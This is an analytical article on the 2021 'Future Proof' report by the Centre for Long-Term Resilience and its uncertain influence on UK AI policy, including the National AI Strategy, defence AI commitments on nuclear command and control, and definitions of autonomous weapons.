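# The "Future Proof" report of 2021 and its influence on UK government policy on AI risk

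## What the report said and asked for

*Future Proof*, by Ord, Mercer and colleagues, recommends how the United Kingdom should prepare for global catastrophes, especially from biological threats and artificial intelligence. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a small London think tank, published it at the start of June 2021. Sixteen weeks later the government published a National AI Strategy, in which it said it took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities whose goals do not match what people intend. Supporters of CLTR have credited the report with shaping policy at the highest levels, and some of its contributors later worked on AI inside government. The report therefore still comes up when people ask whether a small think tank can influence government policy on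 AI risk.

### The setting in 2021

"Future Proof" addressed a government that was just emerging from Covid-19. It put the cost of the pandemic at over £300 billion in 2020 alone and compared the moment to the aftermath of the Second World War, when Britain founded the NHS and helped to set up the United Nations. It argued that the public's will to prevent the next disaster would fade, much as a patient's immunity does. It therefore focused on the next twelve months and, where possible, gave costs for its requests for the coming Spending Review.

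Ministers had already committed to part of what *Future Proof* asked for. In March 2021, they promised in the Integrated Review (*Global Britain in a competitive age*) to produce a national resilience strategy that would cover "low-probability, catastrophic-impact events". They also said they were reviewing the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the government's classified assessment of the main risks to the country, from which the public National Risk Register is derived. A later policy that only carries out these commitments is therefore not evidence of CLTR's influence.

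The Integrated Review offered much less on AI. Ministers wrote about talent, investment, ethical adoption and growing international competition, and named the Office for AI, which later wrote the National AI Strategy, as the driver of policy. Ord and colleagues called the document "surprisingly light on AI". They saw a chance to fill the gap, and in their introduction they offered "Future Proof" as a guide to covering extreme risks in the government's "upcoming AI strategy and biosecurity review".

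It is slightly unclear which AI strategy *Future Proof* meant. Ministers had announced a national one that March, but the passage of the Integrated Review cited in the AI chapter also promises a centre to speed up adoption "across the full spectrum of our capabilities", which sounds more like a reference to the armed forces. Ord and Sophie Dannreuther, a founder of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), repeated the request soon afterwards in CLTR's *Extreme risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, again without saying what the AI strategy should contain.

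### Who wrote it

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) consisted of two people in 2021. Angus Mercer, the chief executive, was a lawyer by training who had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development and had written speeches in the Secretary of State's office, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. The same source says Dannreuther had worked across seven government departments, most recently as a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office. They had first called the organisation Alpenglow. According to CLTR's current *About* page, its purpose was to draw policymakers' attention to long-term problems when urgent business keeps distracting them. The page also lists effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, among CLTR's sources of ideas.

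CLTR's two founders, both former civil servants, had access to Whitehall but needed specific policies to propose. In a note on a $100,000 grant to CLTR, EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) report praises their connections with researchers and officials, but raises the concern that research on the long-run future might not yield enough specific policy recommendations, which would have been "a major block" on CLTR's whole plan. *Future Proof*, with its nineteen recommendations, reads like an answer to that concern, though the founders had presumably begun work on it before the note appeared.

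Most of the expertise came from outside CLTR. The three lead authors were Mercer, Dannreuther and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whose book *The Precipice* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Ord had already advised the Prime Minister's Office, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science. The listed contributors to the AI chapter were three other people: Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk; Jade Leung, then a governance and policy adviser at OpenAI and a member of CLTR's board; and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Haydn Belfield, also at Cambridge, contributed the chapter on research funding, which contains the most expensive AI request.

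Whittlestone had given expert advice to the Office for AI through her university work, so officials could have heard her views without reading the report. She joined the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) as head of AI policy only in 2022, and is named in its announcement, *CLTR announces first two hires beyond the founding team*.

### How the authors described the risk

*Future Proof* uses "extreme risks" for high-impact threats with a global reach, which it divides into global catastrophic risks and existential risks. Global catastrophic risks could cause significant loss of life or value across the world, and the report mentions research papers that set the threshold at the death of a tenth of humanity. Existential risks could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically destroy humanity's potential. This vocabulary was already in use in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, a submission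 to Parliament by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which *Future Proof* cites. The submission uses "extreme risks" for the same two categories and defines them in nearly the same way.

For AI the authors borrow a division into misuse, accident and structural risk, which Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had set out in 2019:

- Misuse means using AI unethically, for instance to make synthetic videos for political disruption.
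- Accidents happen when a system behaves in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car fails to understand its surroundings and crashes. The stakes rise as AI enters power grids and other critical systems.
- Structural risks come from wide use of AI changing incentives and institutions. The authors mention entrenched discrimination, rapid unemployment and the concentration of power in a few companies or states.

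"Future Proof" asserts that widespread deployment of existing AI could "lead or contribute to" extreme risks. Its examples include a car crash and a fake video, which are far less harmful than the death of a tenth of humanity. The report does not trace a path from its examples to a catastrophe of that size, though power concentration comes closest.

The passage on AGI is only one paragraph long. It says that hundreds of scientists gave a median date of 2040 for general human-level AI, that progress would have no reason to stop there, and that a human-level system "not aligned with human objectives and values" would be an extreme risk. "Future Proof" gives no source for the 2040 date, but it probably comes from a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. The 170 respondents gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance of machines that could do most human jobs. In 2016,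 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers using a stricter test, that machines outperform people at every task. Their combined forecast gave an even chance of this by around 2061. "Future Proof" cites only the earlier date, although its executive summary acknowledges "widespread debate and uncertainty". Forecasts have since shifted to earlier dates, and 2040 no longer looks early.

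"Future Proof" graded each policy area by how much attention the government already gave it: green for extensive attention, amber for some but limited attention, and red for almost total neglect. AI got amber. The report praised the Office for AI, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the official guidance on AI ethics, but criticised policymakers for talking about bias, transparency and accountability while putting very few resources into the full spectrum of risks that worried safety researchers. Biosecurity got amber to red. Research funding got green to amber, which is odd because the same chapter calls research on extreme risks significantly underfunded. The grade seems to reflect the strength of British universities more than the money going to safety.

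### The five requests in the AI chapter

"Future Proof" recommended spending £600,000 a year on monitoring AI progress, and warned that a government with no means of tracking AI would always react late. It proposed that officials develop metrics for progress in AI and for its effects on society, either in a new body inside the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) or the Alan Turing Institute, or by expanding the CDEI's existing monitoring. Some of the money would go to outside research on forecasting AI.

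"Future Proof" proposed spending £1.5 million to bring more technical expertise into government, where it said such expertise was "sorely lacking". It recommended a British version of TechCongress, an American scheme that places technologists in Congress, to put AI specialists in both Parliament and the civil service. It also asked for permanent technical posts in departments such as the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, a fund from which agencies could pay specialists' salaries, and AI training for existing civil servants, similar to the Treasury's economics scholarships.

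**No AI in nuclear command, control and communications (no estimate).** A state uses this system, NC3 for short, to order and manage its nuclear weapons. "Future Proof" cited the history of near misses and argued that automation raises the chance of an accidental launch without benefits to match. It asked the Ministry of Defence to work out how Britain could credibly promise to keep AI out of NC3, then to make the promise and seek a multilateral agreement. It also called for Britain to rule out cyber operations, including intelligence gathering, against the NC3 of states that had signed the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

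"Future Proof" wanted AI kept out of the whole nuclear weapons system, including early-warning sensors and communications. In support, it cites a recommendation by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that it describes as similar but which was much narrower. The commission wanted the US government to affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and a state could keep that pledge while using AI elsewhere in the system. Any later British promise needs checking against both recommendations.

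"Future Proof" recommended spending £200,000 on stress-testing the AI systems that the government was building into its armed forces. Each system would be tested during development, training and early deployment, at intervals after that, and again before it was retired. Friendly hackers would attack the software and hardware and try to trick the staff, and military exercises would include adversarial testing. The figure is hard to believe, because it would pay for perhaps two or three specialists, enough to set standards and coordinate but surely not to test the systems of an entire defence ministry.

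**A new definition of lethal autonomous weapons (no estimate).** The Ministry of Defence counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. "Future Proof" objected that this came close to requiring human-level intelligence, and that no system then under research or development would qualify. A ministry pledge not to use autonomous weapons would therefore have ruled out almost nothing. Other governments used less demanding definitions, which made talks at the United Nations harder.

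### AI requests elsewhere in the report

Belfield's chapter proposes the largest single item, a fund of about £35 million a year for compute, the computing power needed to train, run and study AI models. Recent advances had depended on budgets beyond the reach of universities and charities, and "Future Proof" argued that this had pulled research towards short-term aims. The fund would give free or subsidised compute to people working on AI safety, security and alignment, as well as medicine, decarbonisation and open-source alternatives to commercial models. "Future Proof" acknowledges American precedents for the idea. Congress had already ordered a task force to study a national research resource of this kind, and a US commission had recommended one.

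The chapter also asks for more technical safety research in four areas, without giving a cost. Alignment research tries to train systems to learn what people actually want. Robustness means that systems behave as intended on inputs that differ from their training data or that an adversary has designed. Interpretability means inspecting a system's internal workings well enough to judge when to trust it. Assurance means showing that a system is robust enough for high-stakes uses, which traditional methods typically cannot do for deep learning. This chapter, not the AI chapter, explains that a very capable system might be dangerous because it could take harmful actions in pursuing a goal that its designers had specified wrongly. In the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Boosting R&D spending on extreme risks will make Britain safer*, published on the day of the launch, Belfield and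 Tildy Stokes, a consultant to CLTR, argued for funding alignment and interpretability research. They quoted an estimate by Ord that the world spends around $100 million on reducing existential risk, less than it spends each year on ice cream.

The chapter on risk management, to which Sam Hilton of the same Cambridge centre contributed, also recommended a Defence Software Safety Authority, at a cost of £5 million a year, to regulate the safety of military systems that use AI. The rest of the chapter covered how the government handles risk in general. "Future Proof" criticised the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) for tending to leave out future and low-probability risks, using an unclear notion of a "reasonable worst-case scenario", and lacking a proper assessment of the country's vulnerabilities. It proposed spending £8.3 million a year to improve the NSRA and create a Chief Risk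 Officer, who could assign each risk to a minister and hold that minister to account. Units in departments would manage the risks day to day, and an independent institute would audit the whole arrangement.

### What it would have cost

| AI request | Chapter | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compute fund | Research funding | about £35 million |
| Defence Software Safety Authority | Risk management | £5 million |
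| Technical experts in government | AI | £1.5 million |
| Monitoring AI progress | AI | £600,000 |
| Lifetime stress-testing | AI | £200,000 |
| No AI in NC3 | AI | no estimate |
| New weapons definition | AI | no estimate |
| More AI safety research | Research funding | no estimate |
| **Sum of the priced items** | | **about £42.3 million** |

Compute makes up 83% of that sum, and the whole AI chapter about 5%, or £2.3 million. Across all subjects, the priced requests add up to about £53 million a year, about two thirds of it for compute, plus a one-off £3 million prize for technology to identify unknown pathogens. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a later paper from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, recommends the report for its "costed, actionable recommendations". Ten of the nineteen recommendations have a price, but the report does not show how the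 figures were reached, and the unpriced research programme could easily have been one of the larger items.

Nearly all of the AI recommendations in *Future Proof* are for the government itself, such as hiring people, monitoring developments, testing its own weapons and buying computers. The report does not propose legal duties for AI developers, testing of private companies' models before release, or requirements for companies to report accidents or obtain a licence. It suggests only that researchers with subsidised compute might audit commercial systems. This was not because it opposed regulating companies in general. Its biosecurity chapter calls for gene synthesis firms to screen every order for dangerous pathogens, with regulation to follow if the industry could not achieve full coverage voluntarily. The omissions are more likely due to the report's date. ChatGPT was still eighteen months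 away, the report's example of AI progress was a program that played Go, and it never mentions large language models. Pre-release testing of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, later became the centre of British policy.

### How to judge its influence

The early publicity did little to promote the report's AI recommendations. Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) called the report "required reading for leaders around the world" and described AI as one of its two main concerns, but the recommendations it picked out concerned pathogens, spending targets, a treaty and the Chief Risk Officer. The investor Matthew Clifford concentrated on biosecurity when he interviewed Mercer, Dannreuther and a biosecurity contributor for *Future Proof*, a podcast episode named after the report. If the AI chapter reached the officials who mattered, it probably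 did so through private meetings, which the authors offered on the report's opening pages. Such meetings leave few public traces, so the case for influence has to rest on three kinds of evidence.

Timing is the easiest evidence of influence to establish, but it proves the least. The report cannot have caused a policy that ministers announced before June 2021. It might have caused a later one, but timing alone cannot show that it did. The National AI Strategy followed sixteen weeks after the report, which left room for influence, but officials must have drafted much of the strategy before the end of the summer.

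Matching text is better evidence, provided that no other source explains the match. That is hard to establish here because *Future Proof* borrows so much from other sources. A government paper's mention of extreme risks might echo the Cambridge submission to Parliament, and a plan for public compute might come from Washington. An unusual detail would count, such as a promise to keep AI out of every part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), as would a distinctive phrase that appears in *Future Proof* and nowhere earlier.

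Testimony from the people who drafted a policy can settle questions that the documents cannot, especially whether the drafters had read the report or had only talked to Whittlestone or Ord. It is also the scarcest of the three. Most of the public claims about the report's influence come from CLTR and its supporters, who may well be right, but they did not draft the policies and have an interest in the report being seen as influential.

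## The National AI Strategy of September 2021

The AI strategy that Ord and colleagues had hoped to influence came out on 22 September 2021. The Office for AI wrote it. Ministers had set up the office under the AI Sector Deal of 2018, an agreement with the AI industry and researchers worth nearly £1 billion. The office was responsible for AI policy across government. It worked for the business department and the department for digital, culture, media and sport, and served as the secretariat of the AI Council, a panel of outside experts from companies, universities and public bodies.

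Most of the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) is about economic growth. It has three "pillars": investing in skills, data, computing and finance; spreading AI to every industry and region; and governing AI in a way that would win public trust without putting off investors. The foreword, by secretaries of state Kwasi Kwarteng and Nadine Dorries, discusses start-ups, prosperity and climate change but does not mention long-term risk. Dorries had been in her post for a week when the strategy was published, so she can have had little to do with the text.

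The strategy's opening summary lists 39 actions, from school computing programmes to a review of semiconductor supply. Two of them concern long-term or catastrophic risk. The section on the subject, "AI risk, safety, and long-term development", is little more than 300 words long and comes just before the closing pages. An earlier passage on the long term is about the same length. Any influence CLTR had on the treatment of AGI is therefore limited to roughly two pages of a document of more than sixty.

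### What ministers wrote about AGI

Ministers were wary when they first discussed AGI, in the earlier passage. They wrote that since the 1950s people had kept promising advances that stayed "about 20 years away", and that each round of hype had ended in an "AI winter". They granted that AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept" and said that their first concern was the economic and social effect of existing systems.

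The National AI Strategy said that concern about AI safety was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". The government took "the firm stance" that it must watch the technology evolve, take the possibility of AGI seriously and "actively direct the technology in a peaceful, human-aligned direction". The last of these promises was much the largest, and ministers announced very little that would help them keep it. To direct the development of AI, a government needs some power over the companies that build it or a very large research effort of its own, but most of the strategy's 39 actions were studies, consultations, standards and support for industry.

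Ministers went on to argue that AI could disrupt the world as the combustion engine and the internet had, "long before any system 'wakes up'". Safety researchers worry about capable systems that pursue the wrong goals, whether or not those systems have woken up, and "Future Proof" described the danger in those terms. The strategy's different wording is weak evidence that its drafters were not copying from the report.

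The later section, part of the third pillar on governance, opens with the statement that the government takes "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Ministers did not say how likely they thought the risk was or when it might arise, and they turned at once to dangers "here and now" such as deepfakes, foreign misinformation and attacks on critical infrastructure. But they closed the paragraph with two separate things to guard against: the familiar security concern of bad actors using AI, and "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself", which is the concern of AI safety researchers.

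The strategy promised that the Office for AI would coordinate work across government to assess long-term AI safety and risks, including "evaluating technical expertise in government and the value of research infrastructure". The government would also find a "more precise and timely" way of monitoring progress in AI. The Ministry of Defence would explain how it developed and used AI, a national research programme would support safety through its "emphasis on AI theory", and the coming National Resilience Strategy would review the approach to emerging technologies. The Cabinet Office was already taking evidence for the resilience strategy. The Cambridge centre submitted its response, *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021), which Whittlestone and Belfield co-wrote, on 27 September, five days after the AI strategy was published.

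The list for the third pillar ends with Actions 9 and 10. Action 9 repeats the sentence about the Office for AI almost word for word. Action 10 is to find out, with security officials, the armed forces and "leading researchers", how the government could foresee and prevent "catastrophic risks". It does not name a lead department, and its own wording does not mention AI.

The summary at the front words both actions differently. Action 9 becomes a promise to "establish medium and long term horizon scanning functions" within six months, so by March 2022. An auditor could check whether such a function existed, but could not check the coordination of processes in the same way. Action 10 becomes an effort to find out which "public sector actions" could safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks, with a timetable of "next 12 months and beyond".

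### The strategy beside the report

The main evidence that "Future Proof" influenced the strategy is a single paragraph of the strategy that makes promises about expertise, infrastructure and monitoring. The table compares these promises with the requests CLTR had published in June, and includes a looser match on safety research.

| Request in June 2021 | Wording in September 2021 | How close |
|---|---|---|
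| Progress tracking: metrics and forecasting, in a new or enlarged body | A "more precise and timely approach" to monitoring; horizon scanning functions within six months | Close in aim, but with no named body and no budget |
| Technical experts: a fellowship scheme, permanent posts, a salary fund, training | "Evaluating technical expertise in government" | Same subject, but a study of the gap and no hiring |
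| A compute pool for safety research and other socially useful work | Assessing "the value of research infrastructure" | Loose, since infrastructure could mean many things |
| More research on AI safety | A research programme whose emphasis on theory "will support safety" | Loose, since safety is a by-product |

In every row, officials addressed the subject but did not adopt the proposed remedy. "Future Proof" had asked for specific, costed schemes to start within a year. The strategy's risk section and its two actions include no funding, no British equivalent of TechCongress, and no organisation to house the people who would do the monitoring. Elsewhere, the strategy's 39 actions include a review of the country's compute needs, but its purpose is "to support AI innovation, commercialisation and deployment" rather than to give safety researchers machines to work on.

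Ministers also made two commitments that CLTR had not requested. They said they would use the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets the government examine and block takeovers in sensitive industries, against "a small number of potentially concerning actors". They also promised that central government and the security agencies would consider AI, both narrow and more general, "as a top-level security issue". National security officials appear to have contributed both additions.

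### Testing the claim of influence

The boldest claim for the report came from a supporter in an online discussion among effective altruists about whether deliberate effort had ever demonstrably made an existential catastrophe less likely. The supporter answered that *Future Proof* had influenced government policy at the highest levels, and gave the strategy's section on AGI as the example. The two-sentence answer does not explain how the report reached the strategy's drafters. It also makes the section sound more focused on AGI than it is. One sentence in the section names AGI, and much of the rest concerns misinformation, infrastructure, investment powers and responsibilities within government.

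The phrase "the highest levels" had appeared earlier in a weaker claim. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose staff had written parts of "Future Proof", told readers of its *CSER Report May* (2021) that the report had been "well received at the highest levels", which does not mean that ministers acted on it. The centre also mentioned that its director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had discussed such risks with the minister Penny Mordaunt and the official who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat. Both worked in the Cabinet Office, whereas the Office for AI belonged to other departments.

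CLTR did not prompt the government to write a strategy. In January 2021 the AI Council had published a roadmap with sixteen recommendations, the main one being that the government should write a national AI strategy. A House of Lords committee had also asked for a five-year strategy. In February ministers replied in the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that they were considering the Council's idea, and they announced the strategy in March. The Council then spent months consulting people who worked in AI, and surveyed them with the Alan Turing Institute. When CLTR published its report in June, the Office for AI had therefore been gathering advice from elsewhere for nearly half a year. In the finished strategy, ministers thanked the Council for its "central role in gathering evidence".

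None of this explains the passages on AGI. The Lords wanted a strategy to help society benefit from AI without being exploited by it, and to assess whether existing public bodies were adequate to the task. Ministers' reply focused on data sharing, retraining and the training of regulators. Seven months later, the same two departments were writing about non-aligned AGI. Either somebody had urged them to address the subject in the meantime, or some officials already cared about it and saw a chance to raise it.

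The page of the strategy that discusses science fiction links to two outside works, which give a clue to what the drafters had read. Neither is CLTR's report. One is a 2016 magazine article in which Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell defended concern about existential risk from AI. The other is a paper on AI by GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Dafoe led the Oxford centre where Anderljung worked, so the first link does point towards the circle of researchers behind the report, but to an article written five years earlier.

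The strategy's vocabulary is even weaker evidence of the report's influence. The strategy refers to "the extreme risks that could be made real with AGI", and "extreme risks" is CLTR's central term, but the Cambridge centre had already used it in evidence to Parliament. The term AGI does not come from the AI chapter of "Future Proof", which refers to "human-level" intelligence throughout.

Each match in the table also has other possible sources. Monitoring is the closest match, but the UK Government had already told the Lords in February that "AI monitoring" was one of three functions intended for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Whittlestone was also making the case under her own name. In August 2021 she and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published a paper urging governments to measure and monitor AI systems themselves. An official who wanted to improve monitoring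 could have got the idea from several places that summer, two of which involved Whittlestone. Complaints that the civil service lacks technical expertise are far too common to trace to any one source.

The most interesting match is the value of research infrastructure, which does not obviously belong in a list of ways to assess the long-term safety and risks of AI. Its inclusion would make sense if somebody had told officials that safety research was falling behind for lack of computing power, as Belfield argued in the report. The American plans for public compute are the obvious alternative source, but they rested more on competitiveness and on access for universities. This match is the best textual evidence that the report or its authors reached the Office for AI. It does not show which of them did, because Belfield also co-wrote with many others a 2020 report on trustworthy AI development,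 which recommended that governments fund computing power so that academics could check companies' claims.

These researchers also reached policymakers in other ways. In January 2021 Simon Beard of the Cambridge centre and Stephen Cave, who ran a neighbouring centre on the future of intelligence, appeared before the Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, according to its *Corrected oral evidence* (2021). The members present included Lord Browne and Lord Rees, who both later endorsed CLTR's report, and Lord Clement-Jones, to whom ministers addressed their February reply on AI. The hearing, which was about risk in general, took place five months before CLTR published anything on the subject, although a committee of peers does not draft government strategy. Whittlestone had advised the Office for AI directly while still at Cambridge.

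It seems likely that people who worked on "Future Proof" had some effect on those two pages, and quite possible that the report itself did. The paragraph shares three subjects with the report, more than one would expect by chance. But an official could have noted them down from the report in July, or heard about them from Whittlestone or Belfield in a meeting without anyone opening the report, and the paragraph would look much the same either way.

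In a joint statement on the strategy, Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh praised the government for accepting its responsibility to anticipate and manage the risks of AI. They welcomed commitments on horizon scanning, progress monitoring, safety research and "boosting compute capacity for academics". The last was a generous reading, because the government had promised only a review of compute needs in the strategy's summary of actions. They did not mention CLTR's report. This may have been tact, since advisers who advertise their influence risk losing it, so the omission is weak evidence in either direction. Their only demand was that the government "must now back up these commitments with required funding" in the Spending Review, which was five weeks away. They also offered their two institutes' help with the work on catastrophic risk.

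### What became of Actions 9 and 10

Ministers had promised detailed and measurable plans for the first stage of the strategy before the end of 2021, with a set of indicators to follow. The Office for AI was to oversee delivery, and the AI Council was to hold the government to account. The AI Action Plan came out in July 2022. The white paper on regulation, due in early 2022, was also delayed, and ministers published a shorter policy paper in its place that July.

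Some of the other governance actions moved faster. By the end of 2021 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had published its roadmap for AI assurance, and officials had issued a standard for algorithmic transparency in the public sector. Each of those actions required a specific document, so outsiders could see whether it had been published. Actions 9 and 10 required no document, so an official could truthfully have reported progress on either after a few meetings, and the researchers who had welcomed them could not have told how much work had been done.

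In the regulation paper of July 2022, ministers proposed to leave AI to existing regulators, guided by six general principles, and wanted those regulators to focus on high risks rather than hypothetical ones. This did not strictly contradict Action 9, which concerned the government's own assessment of risk and placed no duty on regulators. But in 2022 non-aligned AGI was about as clear an example of a hypothetical risk as a regulator could have named, and a company reading the paper would have had little reason to think the government was worried about it.

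Britain had three prime ministers in the second half of 2022, which probably hindered a programme that depended on departments working together. In February 2023 the Office for AI moved into the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A month later ministers finally published the white paper, which listed horizon scanning among its proposed central government functions. This suggests that the government had not kept its promise to have such functions in place by March 2022, though ministers may have meant a separate function to serve the regulators.

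## Defence and national risk policy from 2022

Many of the AI recommendations in "Future Proof" were outside the Office for AI's remit. Only the Ministry of Defence could promise to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or change the official definition of an autonomous weapon, and most of the systems that Ord and colleagues wanted stress-tested were military. These requests were also more specific than those about expertise and monitoring, so it is easier to tell whether the government met them.

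Defence ministers responded in June 2022 with the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) and a companion policy on responsible use. Russia had invaded Ukraine four months earlier, and the main message was that the armed forces had to adopt AI "at pace and scale" or fall behind. They already had more than 200 AI research programmes. Ministers took safety seriously, but they presented it largely as the best way to adopt AI quickly.

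### AI and nuclear weapons

Ministers promised to maintain human political control of Britain's nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and urged other nuclear states to do the same. Ord and colleagues had asked them not to use AI in those systems at all, but the promise allowed its use.

Before Britain responds to a suspected attack, satellites and radars detect something, analysts and software identify it, officers brief the Prime Minister, the Prime Minister decides what to do, and a communications system carries the order to a submarine. The promise of human political control covers only the Prime Minister's decision, whereas a ban on AI in NC3 would cover every step. The ministry could therefore use machine learning to identify incoming missiles without breaking the promise. If the software mistook a harmless object for a missile, the Prime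 Minister would still be in control, but would have only minutes to decide based on false information.

The promise does rule out the most frightening use of AI. In evidence published by UK Parliament, an expert warned peers about "dead hands", systems authorised in advance to launch nuclear weapons without a further human order. Ministers defended leaving room for AI elsewhere. They accepted that it could encourage "machine-speed escalation", but thought that better modelling and better-informed decisions might make miscalculation less likely. Ord and colleagues had said that the risks would outweigh the benefits, but they had not examined the benefits in detail.

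Six weeks later Britain made a somewhat broader promise, jointly with France and the United States. Their *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), written for that summer's review conference of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, promised human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and assessment. However, an analyst who checks a program's conclusions is also "involved", so the wording still allows AI to do much of the work. The three governments did not list the critical actions, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found that states had still not defined which actions must stay under human oversight.

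There is little sign of CLTR's influence in either promise. The timing fits, but the wording looks more American. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had proposed making a pledge on human authorisation and seeking the same pledge from Russia and China, and the British promise has the same two parts. The Pentagon used almost the same words as the three-government paper in its Nuclear Posture Review that October. The three governments called their promise "long-standing policy", which suggests they did not see it as a concession. Neither British promise included the requested commitment to rule out cyber operations against other states' NC3.

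In December 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems made almost the same request as CLTR. Its summary, *Aspiration vs reality* (UK Parliament, 2023), called for Britain to lead international efforts to prohibit AI in NC3. It warned that an enemy could hack an AI tool or corrupt its training data, and that people could mistake a statistical correlation for a fact. The *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (UK Government, 2024) repeated the 2022 promise almost word for word and did not say whether ministers accepted a ban.

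Later statements did not go much further. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records that Britain endorsed similar language on human control at a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. Lord Coaker, a defence minister in the Labour government elected that year, told a fellow peer that only the Prime Minister could authorise the use of Britain's nuclear weapons, and declined to discuss the details of nuclear command. The UK Defence Journal reported this as *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes*, which went further than what he had said. "Future Proof" had asked the ministry to work out how to make a credible commitment, but outsiders cannot tell how much AI the nuclear system contains while ministers keep the details secret.

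### Defining an autonomous weapon

Ord and colleagues had called the old British definition "almost meaningless" because it required a machine to understand so much. A drone that searched an area on its own and attacked anything resembling a tank would not have counted, because it would not have understood what its commander wanted.

An earlier Lords committee had made the same complaint, criticising the definition for limiting Britain's part in international debate, according to the campaign group Article 36's *Lords AI committee*. But in November 2021 Lord Lancaster, a former defence minister, defended the definition as "quite far-sighted" because it would take account of future developments, according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons Systems Debate* (2021).

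The Ministry of Defence's companion policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), drew a different line. It required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Setting a weapon's limits in advance could be enough, without a person watching in real time. The policy gave the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the ship's defences might have to fire faster than a human could react. In Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, British members of the Stop Killer Robots campaign welcomed the recognition that there was a line to draw but complained about the lack of detail.

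By 2023 the ministry had no operational definition of autonomous weapons, and it told the Lords committee that a narrow one could soon be out of date. The committee disagreed and proposed two definitions. Once activated, a fully autonomous weapon could identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further action by an operator. A partially autonomous weapon would itself make some of the decisions involved in identifying, selecting and attacking targets.

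In February 2024 ministers refused to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons, and were more candid about why. They said that people in the debate tended to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons, which they thought threatened British defence interests while Russia was at war and potential adversaries were unlikely to show similar restraint. They also objected that a definition based on a weapon's potential could cover systems that would never act autonomously in practice. Ord and colleagues had wanted a shared definition to make international talks easier, but ministers resisted one partly because they feared those talks would lead to a ban.

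The government has nevertheless come close to adopting a definition. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, it said that Britain had no "fully autonomous weapon systems", by which it meant weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. As with the old definition, the ministry could deploy a highly autonomous weapon and still truthfully say that it had none, because the ministry decides what involvement suits the context. A speaker in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024) similarly complained that the lack of a definition allowed such denials. Ministers still relied on general assurances in June 2025, when one was asked in Parliament what they were doing to prevent harm from autonomous weapons and cited Britain's legal obligations, its values and its part in international talks,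 according to Westminster Brief's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

CLTR's defence requests may have had more influence on the Lords than on the ministry. The Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee wanted both an international ban on AI in NC3 and a usable definition, which were two of the five requests in the AI chapter. The ban is an unusual enough request for the overlap to count as evidence of influence. One member of the committee, Lord Browne, was a former defence secretary who had endorsed "Future Proof" and was a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The transcript of the committee's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023) lists another visiting researcher from the centre, Taniel Yusef, among the witnesses. But Browne had worked on nuclear risk for years, so he did not need CLTR to alert him to it. The committee could also only make recommendations,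 and ministers adopted neither idea.

### Testing and safety rules

In "Future Proof", CLTR had proposed adding a Defence Software Safety Authority to the Defence Safety Authority, which already had branches for explosives, nuclear safety and medical services. The ministry did not create the new branch. It left the job to the existing authority, which would continue to enforce safety rules and "examine how AI capability can be assured in future". Ministers also promised a centre to assess vulnerabilities in AI systems, and new methods for testing and verifying those systems. Both overlap with the report's request for stress-testing, but any defence ministry buying AI would need something similar.

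The ministry developed its ethical principles for AI with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, later renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) describes the work. The ministry consulted more than a hundred experts over more than eighteen months, so it must have started by the end of 2020, about half a year before CLTR published its report.

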